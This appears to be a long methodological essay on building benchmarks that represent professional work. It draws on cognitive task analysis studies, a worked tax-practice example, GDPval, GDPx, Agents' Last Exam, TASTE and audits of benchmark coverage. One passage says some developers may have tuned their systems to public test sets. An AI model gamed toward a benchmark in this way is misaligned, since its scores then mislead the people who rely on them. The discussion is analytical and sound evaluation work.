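Experienced preparers who are simply asked how they work will leave a lot out, because with years of practice experts stop attending to many of the steps and then have trouble reporting them. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview and observation methods for recovering what experts leave out. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011), six trauma surgeons explained how to open a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers asked each surgeon about the goal, the equipment, the steps, the alternatives at each decision and the conditions for choosing one. They wrote up each interview, had the surgeon correct it, merged the six documents into one and sent that to all six for another round of corrections.

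Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much experts omit without such an interview. They filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, with instructions to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they interviewed the surgeons, drew up a list of steps and decisions, and checked the films against it. The surgeons had mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions, so they had left out between 57% and 75%. One item on the list was judging how hard to push without causing harm, which a trainee would presumably want to know. (The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The appendix lists 16, and a quarter of 14 isn't a whole number, so 16 is probably right.)

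The figure 70% recurs in this literature, but it doesn't always measure the same thing. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark) says that experts omit about 70% of their decisions. *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction* (Jury, 2015) reviews earlier work by Feldon and Clark and gives the figure as "up to 70%". It also reports a study by Feldon in which 70% was the share of experts who were unaware of the strategies they used.

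The studies behind the figure are small. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found that surgeons describing an emergency shunt without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, but the structured interview used for comparison was with only one surgeon. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons omitted an average of 73% of the decisions on a list of only five, or about 11 omissions out of a possible 15.

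In Jury's own study, three experienced English teachers explained how they teach expository writing, and they left out 46%, 65% and 54% of the 52 decisions on the final list. Jury reports an average of 41%, but this includes a fourth teacher, who reviewed the finished list and got credit for everything they agreed with. Without the fourth teacher, the average is 55%.

Even 55% may overstate how much the teachers forgot, because Jury made the list by pooling what they said. Only 31 of its 333 steps came from all three teachers, and about three-quarters came from just one. Some of the steps that only one teacher gave must reflect different ways of teaching, since the list includes several routes through peer review, for example. If three experts used entirely different methods, and each described theirs completely in a list of the same length, each would seem to omit two-thirds of the pooled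 list. Surgeons doing a standard procedure probably differ less than teachers do, but Sullivan and colleagues also drew their list from the surgeons they were testing, and found no outside standard to compare it with.

So a builder shouldn't treat 70% as a constant. In these studies experts typically left out half or more of the decisions on the list, though some of the gap may be disagreement. The gap is still large and may be worst where the thinking is hardest. *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010) examined how researchers explained their own problem-solving while they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and errors were more frequent where the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building mental models.

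Structured interviews recover only part of what is missing. In the 2014 study, prompting raised the average share of steps that a surgeon described from 44% to 66%, which still left out about a third. Some evidence suggests that the recovered steps matter. Campbell and colleagues found that trainees taught from the surgeons' merged document scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, against 15.14 for trainees taught in the usual way. However, the test checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching material, so the test favored the first group.

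The work is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues put it at 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured. Jury compared three separate interviews with a faster method from a parallel study, in which one expert gave a full interview and others corrected and extended the result. The faster method took about nine hours of interviews instead of nearly twelve and found 51 decisions instead of 52, but only 159 actions instead of 281. It could still suit a benchmark well, since the decisions are harder to learn about in other ways. Militello (2026) also describes a simplified set of methods, first published in 1998, for people with no training in cognitive psychology.

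### Observation and logs

An observer doesn't have to rely on anybody's memory. For *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams*, researchers watched ten spinal procedures in German operating theatres. They also read documents, held interviews and convened an expert panel. They identified 21 sub-steps for the surgeons, 20 for the nurses and 22 for the anaesthetists. A description based on surgeons alone would have missed about two-thirds of these. Similarly, a description of the work in a tax practice may leave out the receptionist who chases missing papers.

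An observer who sees a tax preparer stare at a receipt for a minute can't tell what the preparer is deciding. People may also work more carefully when somebody is watching. The timing of a visit matters too, because 55% of tax preparers in O*NET's survey described their work as seasonal, so a week in October would not represent the whole year. Logs such as time sheets, software histories and emails cover the whole year cheaply, and are probably the best source for how people divide their hours. But they miss most of what happens on the telephone, and staff who fill in a time sheet on Friday afternoon rely partly on memory.

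Because the methods miss different things, it makes sense to combine them, starting with those that take the least effort. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* has two to four experts break an operation into steps from video, then hold a workshop to list the skills, risks and likely errors at each step. The analyst uses that draft to plan the cognitive task analysis. The tax practice could start with its logs, then review the incidents, and save the long interviews for the decisions that the incidents point to.

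### Choosing a unit

These methods produce long lists, and the builder has to decide how finely to divide the work. The work activities that Hua and colleagues recommend are a convenient size. If computing and advising have separate scores, the practice could use a system that computes well even if it advises badly. Work activities also let the builder compare inspection in a tax office with inspection in a laboratory, for example.

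To find out which activities recur across professions, Hua and colleagues worked from O*NET's statements:

1. They took occupations that need at least a medium level of preparation and, with a language model's help, removed statements that were mainly about manual, performative or routine clerical work. This left 12,464 statements.
2. A stricter screen left 8,372 of these for grouping. They used a fixed prompt to rewrite each one without its profession's vocabulary.
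3. Software converted each phrase into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings lay close together, and a clustering algorithm found 108 groups.
4. A language model summarised the groups, and an expert panel reviewed the broader activities that resulted. The panel rejected the first three versions, with 38, 39 and 16 activities, and settled on the fourth, with 18.
5. They applied the 18 labels to all 12,464 statements.

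The largest activity is analysis, with 1,732 statements, followed by administration with 1,517. Rule-enforcement has only 30. These counts are unsuitable as weights because they show how many statements O*NET has about an activity, not how long anyone spends on it. Hua and colleagues also had a language model sort 5,826 entries from ESCO, the European classification of skills and occupations, into the same activities. The model placed 98.3% of them, but the proportions were quite different from those in O*NET. Advising made up 3.2% in O*NET and 8.9% in ESCO, while troubleshooting made up 7.2% and 2.1%, partly because ESCO lists workers' skills and O*NET lists their tasks.

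The number 18 is a panel's judgement about a convenient level of detail, and another panel could reasonably have stopped at 25. The first screen is a bigger worry for a tax practice, because chasing clients for papers may look like routine clerical work, but nobody can prepare the return without them. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET's statements leave out local procedures, tools and responsibilities, and they offer the inventory as a starting point. It is still useful as a shared vocabulary, and *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) has already used O*NET to audit what existing benchmarks cover.

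### Can a list contain the work?

Some philosophers and social scientists would object that no such list can capture the work itself. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how they do it. An experienced preparer may likewise feel that a set of accounts is wrong before finding any error in it. If Polanyi is right, poor recall doesn't fully explain the surgeons' omissions, and no interviewer will get the whole skill into words.

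Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, raised a different objection in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She argued that people use a plan as one resource among others while they respond to the materials, tools and people around them, rather than simply carrying it out. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan the whole route, then abandon the plan once the current takes hold of the boat. On this view, the practice uses "gathering records" for very different actions. One client brings in a shoebox of receipts, and another has to get the papers from a former husband who won't answer the phone.

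A test can check a skill without putting it into words, which partly answers Polanyi. An examiner can find out whether people recognise faces by showing them photographs, without any theory of how recognition works. Similarly, a builder can give a system the accounts that made the preparer uneasy and see whether it finds the error. Suchman accepts that the canoeist's plan is useful, because it gets the boat into a good position at the top of the rapids. A task list can likewise show a builder where to look for real cases, which contain much of the local detail.

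This answers much of the objection but not all of it. The builder still has to know which cases to collect, and if the preparers can't say what made them uneasy, the builder may collect accounts that lack it. Part of the work is also noticing that something needs doing. A task with instructions to look for missing income leaves that part out. A list based on one practice also covers only that practice's work, and a problem like the former husband may come up there regularly or never. I still think describing the work is worthwhile, but builders should expect gaps in the description and leave some room for cases that fit none of its headings.

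### A blueprint for the tax practice

Suppose the builder has estimated from time sheets and software logs how the practice spends its hours, and has used several years of amended returns, penalties and complaints to trace each costly error to the activity where it began. The shares below are invented, and the second column gives the closest matching activity from Hua and colleagues.

| Work in the practice | Nearest work activity | Share of hours | Share of costly errors | Average of the two |
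|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering records | Record-keeping | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Deciding unclear items | Analysis | 20% | 45% | 32.5% |
| Computing returns | Procedure-execution | 25% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Review | Inspection | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Advising clients and answering the authority | Advising, representation | 15% | 15% | 15% |

An unclear item might be a laptop that a shopkeeper uses for her accounts and her children use for homework. Such items take up a fifth of the hours but cause nearly half of the costly errors.

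Any of the last three columns could serve as the blueprint, and the choice can change which system ranks higher. For example, suppose one system fails only at deciding unclear items and another fails only at gathering records. The first scores 80% and the second 70% with weights based on hours, but the scores become 55% and 85% with weights based on errors.

The owner's purpose should decide between them. The owner should weight by hours to estimate how much staff time a system might save, and by errors to judge whether it can safely prepare returns without supervision. A score based on the average would be hard to interpret because it measures neither time nor risk, so reporting both scores would be more useful.

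The error column needs some caution because it records the mistakes people make with the tools they have. Computing returns accounts for only 10% of costly errors in this practice, partly because the preparers' tax software does the arithmetic. An AI system working without that software might make most of its costly errors in computing returns, but those errors would have little effect on its score if the blueprint gave computing 10% of the weight.

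## Choosing which tasks to include

The blueprint for the tax practice gives each activity a share of the test, but somebody still has to pick the cases. Suppose the builder writes tasks for only two of the five activities, deciding unclear items and computing returns, because those have answers that a colleague can check. (All figures for the practice are again invented.) An AI system succeeds at 60% of the deciding tasks and 96% of the computing tasks. Deciding takes 20% of the practice's hours and computing takes 25%, so the score weighted by hours is

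(0.20 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.96) / (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 80%.

Computing tasks are much quicker to write than deciding tasks, because the builder can change the figures in an old return and let the tax software produce the answer key. If the builder writes nine computing tasks for each deciding task and takes a plain average, the score is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 92%. If the two kinds of task are instead weighted by their share of costly errors (45% for deciding and 10% for computing), the same system scores 67%.

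The builder can keep the cheap tasks without inflating the score by averaging scores within each activity, then applying the blueprint's weights to those averages. Pollsters make a similar correction when their sample includes too many pensioners. But reweighting can't help with gathering records, review or advice, because there are no tasks for them.

### Rules for choosing

A benchmark meant for more than one office also needs a rule for choosing between occupations or fields. Builders have several to choose from, and each suits a different use of the score:

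- Sampling by output or wages puts the tasks where the most money changes hands. This suits someone estimating what automation might be worth. It gives little weight to work that employers pay badly for, such as personal care.
- Sampling by employment counts every worker once. If 100,000 specialists earn $200,000 each and 400,000 clerks earn $50,000 each (invented figures), the two groups have the same wage bill, but the clerks get four times as many tasks under this rule. It suits a forecast of how many people will find their work changed.
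- Sampling by consequence favours cases in which a mistake is expensive. Like the error-based weights for the tax practice, it suits decisions about supervision.
- Sampling where the best models matter most leaves out work that cheaper models already do well enough. It suits tracking the strongest systems, but someone has to predict where they will matter.
- Sampling by convenience takes tasks that already exist or that a program can mark. The test is then cheap enough to run often, which may be all that a developer needs to compare two versions of a system on one kind of work.

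When tasks are chosen for their consequences, the score needs particularly careful interpretation. *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, has 50 test environments and favours cases with hidden problems. In one of them Anna, who has moved out of her condo, asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly found that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop satisfying the rule around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale were delayed. Most clients of an ordinary practice have no such deadline. A failure rate on cases like Anna's would therefore overstate how often the system fails clients, although it might be the right figure for deciding how closely to check its advice.

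### GDPval and the wage bill

GDPval, the source of the grants task, is the best-known example of sampling by output and wages. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how OpenAI built it:

1. They took every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, which gave nine sectors.
2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it.
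3. They had a language model, GPT-4o, label each of the occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations in which at least 60% of the weighted tasks were digital.
4. From each sector they took the five remaining occupations with the highest total wages.
5. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (the average was 14) to write tasks based on their own work. Each task went through at least three human reviews.
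6. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 for each of 44 occupations. They released 220 of these.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists five occupations for each of nine sectors except retail, which has four: pharmacists, shop supervisors, general managers and private detectives. The total is therefore 44, not 45. OpenAI calls the 60% threshold a starting point, and a different threshold would have changed which occupations qualified.

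The procedure is useful because outsiders can follow it and dispute each step. Together the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, so they are a substantial part of the economy. But the procedure uses wages only to select occupations, and it selects the same number from each sector. Concierges are therefore included under real estate, while the sixth-largest digital occupation in professional services is left out however much its members earn. Each occupation also has the same number of tasks, so a plain average over the tasks gives concierges as much weight as software developers. To measure success per dollar of wages, the results have to be weighted by each occupation's total wages.

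Within an occupation, the sample of tasks depends on what the professionals chose to submit and what the benchmark's builders could use. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. Their occupations include child and family social workers, and most of that work seems to involve at least one of these. The tasks therefore probably represent social workers' paperwork better than their work as a whole. In a later version of the paper, they narrowed the abstract's claim to "digital knowledge-work tasks", which fits the sample better.

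Even when the occupations stay the same, a different set of tasks can change how systems rank. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation and training data to AI developers, has tested systems on its own held-out extension of GDPval. On the public tasks, Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five systems listed (78.6%) and Grok 4.6 the highest (86.0%). On Mercor's tasks, Fable 5 came first with 65.3% and Grok 4.6 came third with 61.8%. Harder tasks would explain why all five scores fell, but less easily why the order changed. Some developers may also have tuned their systems to the public tasks. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they did, and Mercor benefits commercially if developers come to distrust public test sets.

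### GDPx and the frontier

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models are worth their high price, so they think anyone tracking those models should test them in those sectors. All three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells industry analysis, and they launched GDPx through its paid newsletter.

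GDPx covers eleven domains: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading, law, alignment research and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help build better AI systems). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised data suppliers for the 206 tasks.

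Their argument is sound for the use they have in mind. If a cheap model can already draft a tenancy letter, testing the most expensive model on tenancy letters reveals little about progress. But the argument doesn't show that GDPval's builders were wrong, because they wanted to learn about the economic effects of AI more generally. Sampling by wages also relies on figures that statisticians have already collected, while the choice of domains for GDPx relies on a forecast. GDPx can't be used to check that forecast, because its scores wouldn't show it if models suddenly became very useful to local governments.

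A firm that analyses the AI industry has good reason to care about chips, trading and the automation of AI research, and its customers presumably do too. A labour ministry that used GDPx would adopt those priorities along with the tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, a gap of about six tasks if every task counts equally. The choice of domains also complicates the scores, because in cybersecurity, biology and alignment the developers' safety filters sometimes block the strongest models from attempting a task, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three domains, and consider both rankings defensible. A company that wants to use a model for biology should count the blocked tasks, but a researcher studying what the model can do should not.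 This problem will probably be common in benchmarks that concentrate on the most powerful uses of AI, since developers restrict some of those uses.

### How an admission rule shapes the sample

Kan and colleagues make the same complaint about Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, published in June 2026. The benchmark uses O*NET, but not GDP. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped occupations that involve similar work with software and dropped sectors whose core work isn't digital, which gave them 55 subfields in 13 domains. Experts submit projects they have already completed, and each project must meet three rules to be included.

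- It must be representative, meaning that it matches professional practice and uses the software that experts would use. To turn a flat drawing into a three-dimensional model, for example, architects should be using Rhino or SolidWorks rather than AutoCAD.
- It must be complex, meaning a whole deliverable that would take an expert substantial time. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small. Moving a running cheetah into footage of another race is acceptable, because the system has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours.
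- It must be verifiable, either against a reference output or by an unambiguous rubric tied to something observable. "Design an RPG game with monsters" fails. Reproducing an existing game passes, because a program can play both versions with the same moves and compare the maps, characters and events.

The last example shows how much the verifiability rule can change the work. Someone reproducing a game doesn't have to decide what would be fun, as its designer did. The rule excludes some open-ended work entirely and admits other work only after the builders have turned it into copying. The reviewers also send back for redesign any task that could be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks correct.

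In the tax practice, computing returns would pass easily, and deciding unclear items would pass wherever the law gives one answer. Advising a shopkeeper on whether to form a company would mostly fail, because good advisers might disagree. A builder who adopted the rule would keep roughly the two activities that the invented benchmark already tests.

Sun and colleagues have a reasonable defence for choosing tasks that can be scored automatically. GDPval relies on experts to compare products, which is expensive, while automatic scoring makes it possible to test many systems on long tasks. But they also say that an agent that passes would show that it is ready for sustained work in the profession. Their sample supports this only for work whose results a program or a strict rubric can check.

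Agents' Last Exam has 1,490 task instances, of which 150 are public, 1,017 are private and 323 were still waiting for final checks at publication. In the first published results, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software did best, with full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code got 22.0%. On the 38 hardest tasks, the best result was one task passed (2.6%), and most systems passed none. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released the stronger models that lead on GDPx, so current systems would probably score higher.

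The low scores at the top level also partly result from selection. Sun and colleagues describe their difficulty tiers by how well current agents do on them, and the hardest tier consists of tasks that most agents fail, so a near-zero starting score there is unsurprising. Later rises will be more informative, because they will show agents doing work that earlier agents couldn't.

### Covering sequences of tools

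Benchmark builders can also measure coverage without a list of occupations. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage by the sequence of tools that a correct solution uses. It starts from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The system being tested talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to look up or change records, and passes if the records end up correct.

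Authors of such tasks usually invent a customer's problem and then work out which tools would solve it. Keren and colleagues object that nobody following this method ever surveys the possible combinations of tools, so the benchmark contains whichever ones the authors happened to think of. Their method, TASTE, reverses the order:

1. A statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool on the basis of the few before it. A language model judges whether a realistic problem could call for that sequence.
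2. The statistical model updates its counts after each judgement. Apart from an exponent that changes during training, the probability of choosing tool *t* next is proportional to S⁺(*t*) / S⁻(*t*)^λ. Here S⁺ and S⁻ estimate how often *t* follows the same tools in plausible and implausible sequences, and λ sets how much the implausible ones count. The model learns to avoid changing a reservation after cancelling it, for instance.
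3. A clustering program sorts 2,000 sequences into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks, and picks the most central sequence from each group. It measures the distance between two sequences by the changes needed to turn one into the other. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights costs 0.33, because the tools do similar jobs. Replacing a tool that reads records with one that alters them costs 1.
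4. A language model writes a customer problem and a set of records to fit each chosen sequence. Further checks test whether the task is solvable.
5. The method then makes the tasks harder, by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative and by adding misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

The new tasks were more varied. The average distance between sequences rose by up to 124%, and the proportion of distinct short runs of tools by up to 111%. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks but between 28% and 61% on the new ones. Keren and colleagues argue that high scores on the old benchmark often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. But the final step was designed to make the tasks harder, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the earlier success depended on narrow coverage.

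The method can reveal gaps that an author wouldn't notice, but not how common each kind of problem is. Every group gets one task, whether real customers bring that problem daily or once a year, and a language model judges what is realistic. An airline could improve on this by using its service logs to weight the groups.

Tool sequences are also a poor guide when a task is hard because it requires judgement. In the tax practice, a preparer might take the same steps in the software to enter a laptop used only for the business and one that the children also use. TASTE would treat the two cases as near-duplicates, although the second is the kind of item that causes costly errors.

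### What existing benchmarks cover

Benchmark builders may each have good reasons for the tasks they choose and still leave the same work untested. Wang and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the 1,016 occupations in O*NET. Many tasks in large benchmarks are near repeats, so they drew batches of five from each benchmark until new batches added almost nothing, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 matched each task to every job family and skill it involved. Because a task can belong to several families, this produced 19,179 job-family matches. Two human annotators checked 90 random tasks, with agreement of about 90%.

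The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, reports 8,622 examples in computer and mathematical occupations, about 45% of the matches, although those occupations account for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of the matches. The skills tested are mainly getting information and working with computers, with little interaction with other people.

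A benchmark can have many tasks and still cover few kinds of work. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks in only 6 of the 23 job families. GDPval's 220 public tasks span 11 families and involve more of the 41 skills than any other benchmark in the audit. All 43 benchmarks together cover 13 families and 35 skills. These counts are generous, because one matching task is enough for a family to count.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results easy to check. They infer this from the distribution of tasks rather than from asking the builders. They also acknowledge that better software engineering could speed up other work and that convenient benchmarks have allowed rapid progress in methods, so the imbalance has some justification.

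Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, uses a similar method but a stricter standard. Mercor selected 29 benchmarks and had a language model match their prompts to O*NET's tasks for 923 occupations. A task counts as covered only if at least five prompts match it. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

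The two audits can give quite different impressions of the same field:

| Job family | Digital share of the work (Wang and colleagues) | Share of benchmark matches (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations with a covered task (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |

Law looks barely covered in one column of the table and well covered in another. The third column shows the share of builders' effort that goes into legal work, and the last shows whether an occupation has any task with five or more prompts. Neither column measures whether the tasks represent lawyers' everyday work. Mercor found many prompts for lawyers' tasks but hardly any for those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree.

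Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a large total wage bill, and concludes that the AI community is starting with the largest labour markets. Its choice of benchmarks may have strengthened this pattern. It preferred benchmarks with economically valuable tasks. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, largely because software engineering and research would otherwise have dominated.

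The 90% figure needs more caution than the general finding. Mercor says that its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which biases coverage downwards, and that leaving out benchmarks on which models already do very well may have the same effect. A language model also produced the estimate of working hours, and many of the uncovered hours are physical work, which no office benchmark would try to cover. Mercor also has a commercial interest in reporting gaps. According to its *Frontier data for frontier AI*, the top five AI labs use its services, and *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced $750 million in new funding to expand Mercor's work on evaluation and training. Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found large gaps, so Mercor's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the exact percentage than to doubt that the gaps exist.

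### How much the untested work could matter

Without further evidence, a score of 80% on two of the tax practice's five activities implies nothing about the other three. But the owner can still work out how far the success rate over all the work could be from that score.

The earlier formula for omitted work applies here. With coverage *c*, score *s* and an unknown success rate *q* on the untested work, the success rate over all the work is

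*T* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

The system can't succeed at less than none of the untested work or more than all of it, so *q* lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives

*cs* ≤ *T* ≤ *cs* + (1 − *c*).

Deciding and computing take 45% of the hours, so *c* = 0.45, and *s* = 0.80. The lower limit is 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36, and the upper limit is 0.36 + 0.55 = 0.91. The system might therefore succeed at anywhere from 36% to 91% of the practice's work, weighted by hours.

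The gap between the limits is 1 − *c*, whatever the score. Adding another thousand computing tasks would make the estimate of *s* more precise but leave the gap at 55 points. The gap is wider at the national scale. If benchmarks cover 10% of working hours, as Mercor's estimate suggests, a system with perfect scores on all of them could succeed at anything from 10% to 100% of the work.

The calculation works only if *s* and *c* use the same weights. If the builder uses the 92% from the plain average, the range becomes 42% to 97%. That lower limit is too high, because a system that failed at all the untested work would succeed at only 36% of the total. The limits also ignore chance variation in the score, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. They describe success per hour of work, not the share of returns the system could finish alone, which may be zero if it can't gather records.

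An owner who knows something about the untested work can narrow the range. If it seems safe to assume that the system is no better at dealing with clients and their papers than at the tested activities, then *q* is at most *s*, and the upper limit falls from 91% to 80%. Anyone who relies on this assumption should state it and give a reason for it.

Testing more of the work is safer. Adding tasks on gathering records would raise coverage from 45% to 75% of hours and narrow the range of possible overall scores from 55 points to 25, whatever the system scored on them. A few tasks would give only a rough score for gathering records, but the owner would still learn more from them than from a hundred more computing tasks.

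## Deciding what each task keeps and what it simplifies

The owner of the tax practice agrees to add tasks on gathering records, and the builder starts with a shopkeeper's file from last year. (The practice and its figures are still invented.) The file contains bank statements, a bag of receipts, two versions of one income form and an email thread in which a preparer asks three times for an invoice. The builder could give an AI system the whole file and have somebody answer its questions as the shopkeeper, or type the relevant facts on one page and ask how much tax is due. Both tasks would come from real work, but the same system might pass one and fail the other.

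Most benchmark tasks lie somewhere between these two, because their builders kept some features of the work and removed others.

### Nine features of real work

The table lists nine features that make professional work hard and how builders usually simplify each one. The third column is about AI systems, and people might react differently.

| Feature of the work | Usual simplification | Likely effect on an AI system | Claim that it rules out |
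|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | The prompt states the problem | Easier | The system notices what needs doing |
| Incomplete or conflicting information | The folder holds every fact, once | Easier | The system can work from clients' own records |
| Tools | No tools, or a few that never fail | Harder without tools; easier with perfect ones | The system can (or can't) do the job with ordinary software |
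| Other people | All the instructions come in the first message | Usually easier; harder if a question would have helped | The system can work with clients and colleagues |
| Long duration | One sitting, from a fresh start | Easier | The system can see a case through |
| Changing conditions | Nothing changes unless the system changes it | Easier | The system notices when its facts are out of date |
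| Opponents | Nobody resists | Easier | The system would beat people who are trying to stop it |
| Cost of error | Every failure counts the same | Easier | The system is safe to leave alone |
| Feedback | A checker reports success at once, or nobody comments at all | Easier with a checker; harder with no comments | The system can judge its own work, or can improve a draft after review |

A prompt that states the problem can remove the hardest part of a job. Surge AI ran the case of Anna's condo, from its DAYJOB tax benchmark, five times on each of two models. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned the deadline after which she could lose her tax break, and Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time. If both models had been equally likely to mention it, a split this extreme would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (2 chances in 252). Both models might well have earned full marks on a task that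 only required choosing between the two sale dates. This is one case, though, and Surge AI picked it to show what its benchmark can reveal. In another of its cases, a firm that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs covers five states. If the task were to calculate the tax due in all five, the system would no longer have to discover the problem.

Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work as worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because the model struggled to work out the context. The researchers removed several kinds of help together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They also tested only GPT-5 this way, and professionals might have done worse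 with the shorter prompts too. Experts had rated 89% of the original tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work. A detailed brief may therefore be realistic for some of these jobs.

Tax benchmarks show a much larger difference between tidy and messy information, although the comparison is rough. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) gives models the facts about a household and asks for its taxes and benefits. At the end of September, Claude Opus 5.5 got 93.7% of the amounts exactly right and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 92.1%. On DAYJOB, where a typical task comes with 30 files, Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% of attempts and Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8%, the highest rate of any model.

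Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A DAYJOB attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the task's criteria. If a task had 20 criteria and a model had a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet at least 19 only about 52% of the time. So the strict threshold could account for about half of the gap, and the two benchmarks also contain different questions. To find out how much the mess itself lowers scores, a builder has to test models on the same tasks with and without it.

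Low scores on messy tasks also don't show that people would do better. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four of its accounting tasks. They averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Barton limits the finding to medium-length, well-defined tasks. The subtitle, "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", omits that limit, although junior accountants presumably also do some poorly defined tasks.

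Removing tools usually makes a task harder. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information needed for a tax return, and the best models of the time still calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly. An opinion piece in Accounting Today points out that the models had no tax engine, the software that does the calculation. Few preparers would work without one. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an AI system connected to tax software would perform, though the benchmark is a fair test of whether a model can do the calculation unaided.

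The way a system submits its answer can also affect its results. PolicyEngine required many models to submit answers through a tool, and found that this switched off extended reasoning in three Claude models. The requirement therefore disadvantaged one company's models more than others' for a reason unrelated to tax. PolicyEngine has rerun the three models without the requirement and plans to change the rule.

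Including other people in a task is expensive, so most builders leave them out. DAPLab's *TaxBench* (2026), which a group at Columbia University is still developing, will at least test whether a system asks for missing information. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) took a more elaborate approach, using language models to play the staff of 23 organisations, who assigned work, reviewed it and kept the files. One simulated firm started with 27 files and added 470 documents over 181 simulated days. The builders then froze the files at the moment when a staff member assigned a piece of work, and edited the assignment into a self-contained task. The system being tested has to deal with drafts and decisions that colleagues left behind, and it can't see files that its role wouldn't give it access to. But the simulation doesn't continue while the system works. Language models also produced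 the disorder in the files, which may differ from that of a real office, although 71 experts commented on the tasks and marking criteria, including on whether the tasks were realistic.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long-horizon when the result depends on remembering earlier events, keeping track of what depends on what, or recovering from trouble. The length of a run is a poor measure of this, because repeated failures can make a twenty-operation task take eighty. The paper also describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the system. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A builder who cuts a tax return into ten short tasks, each with correct starting figures, removes the chance that an error in the second task spoils the ninth.

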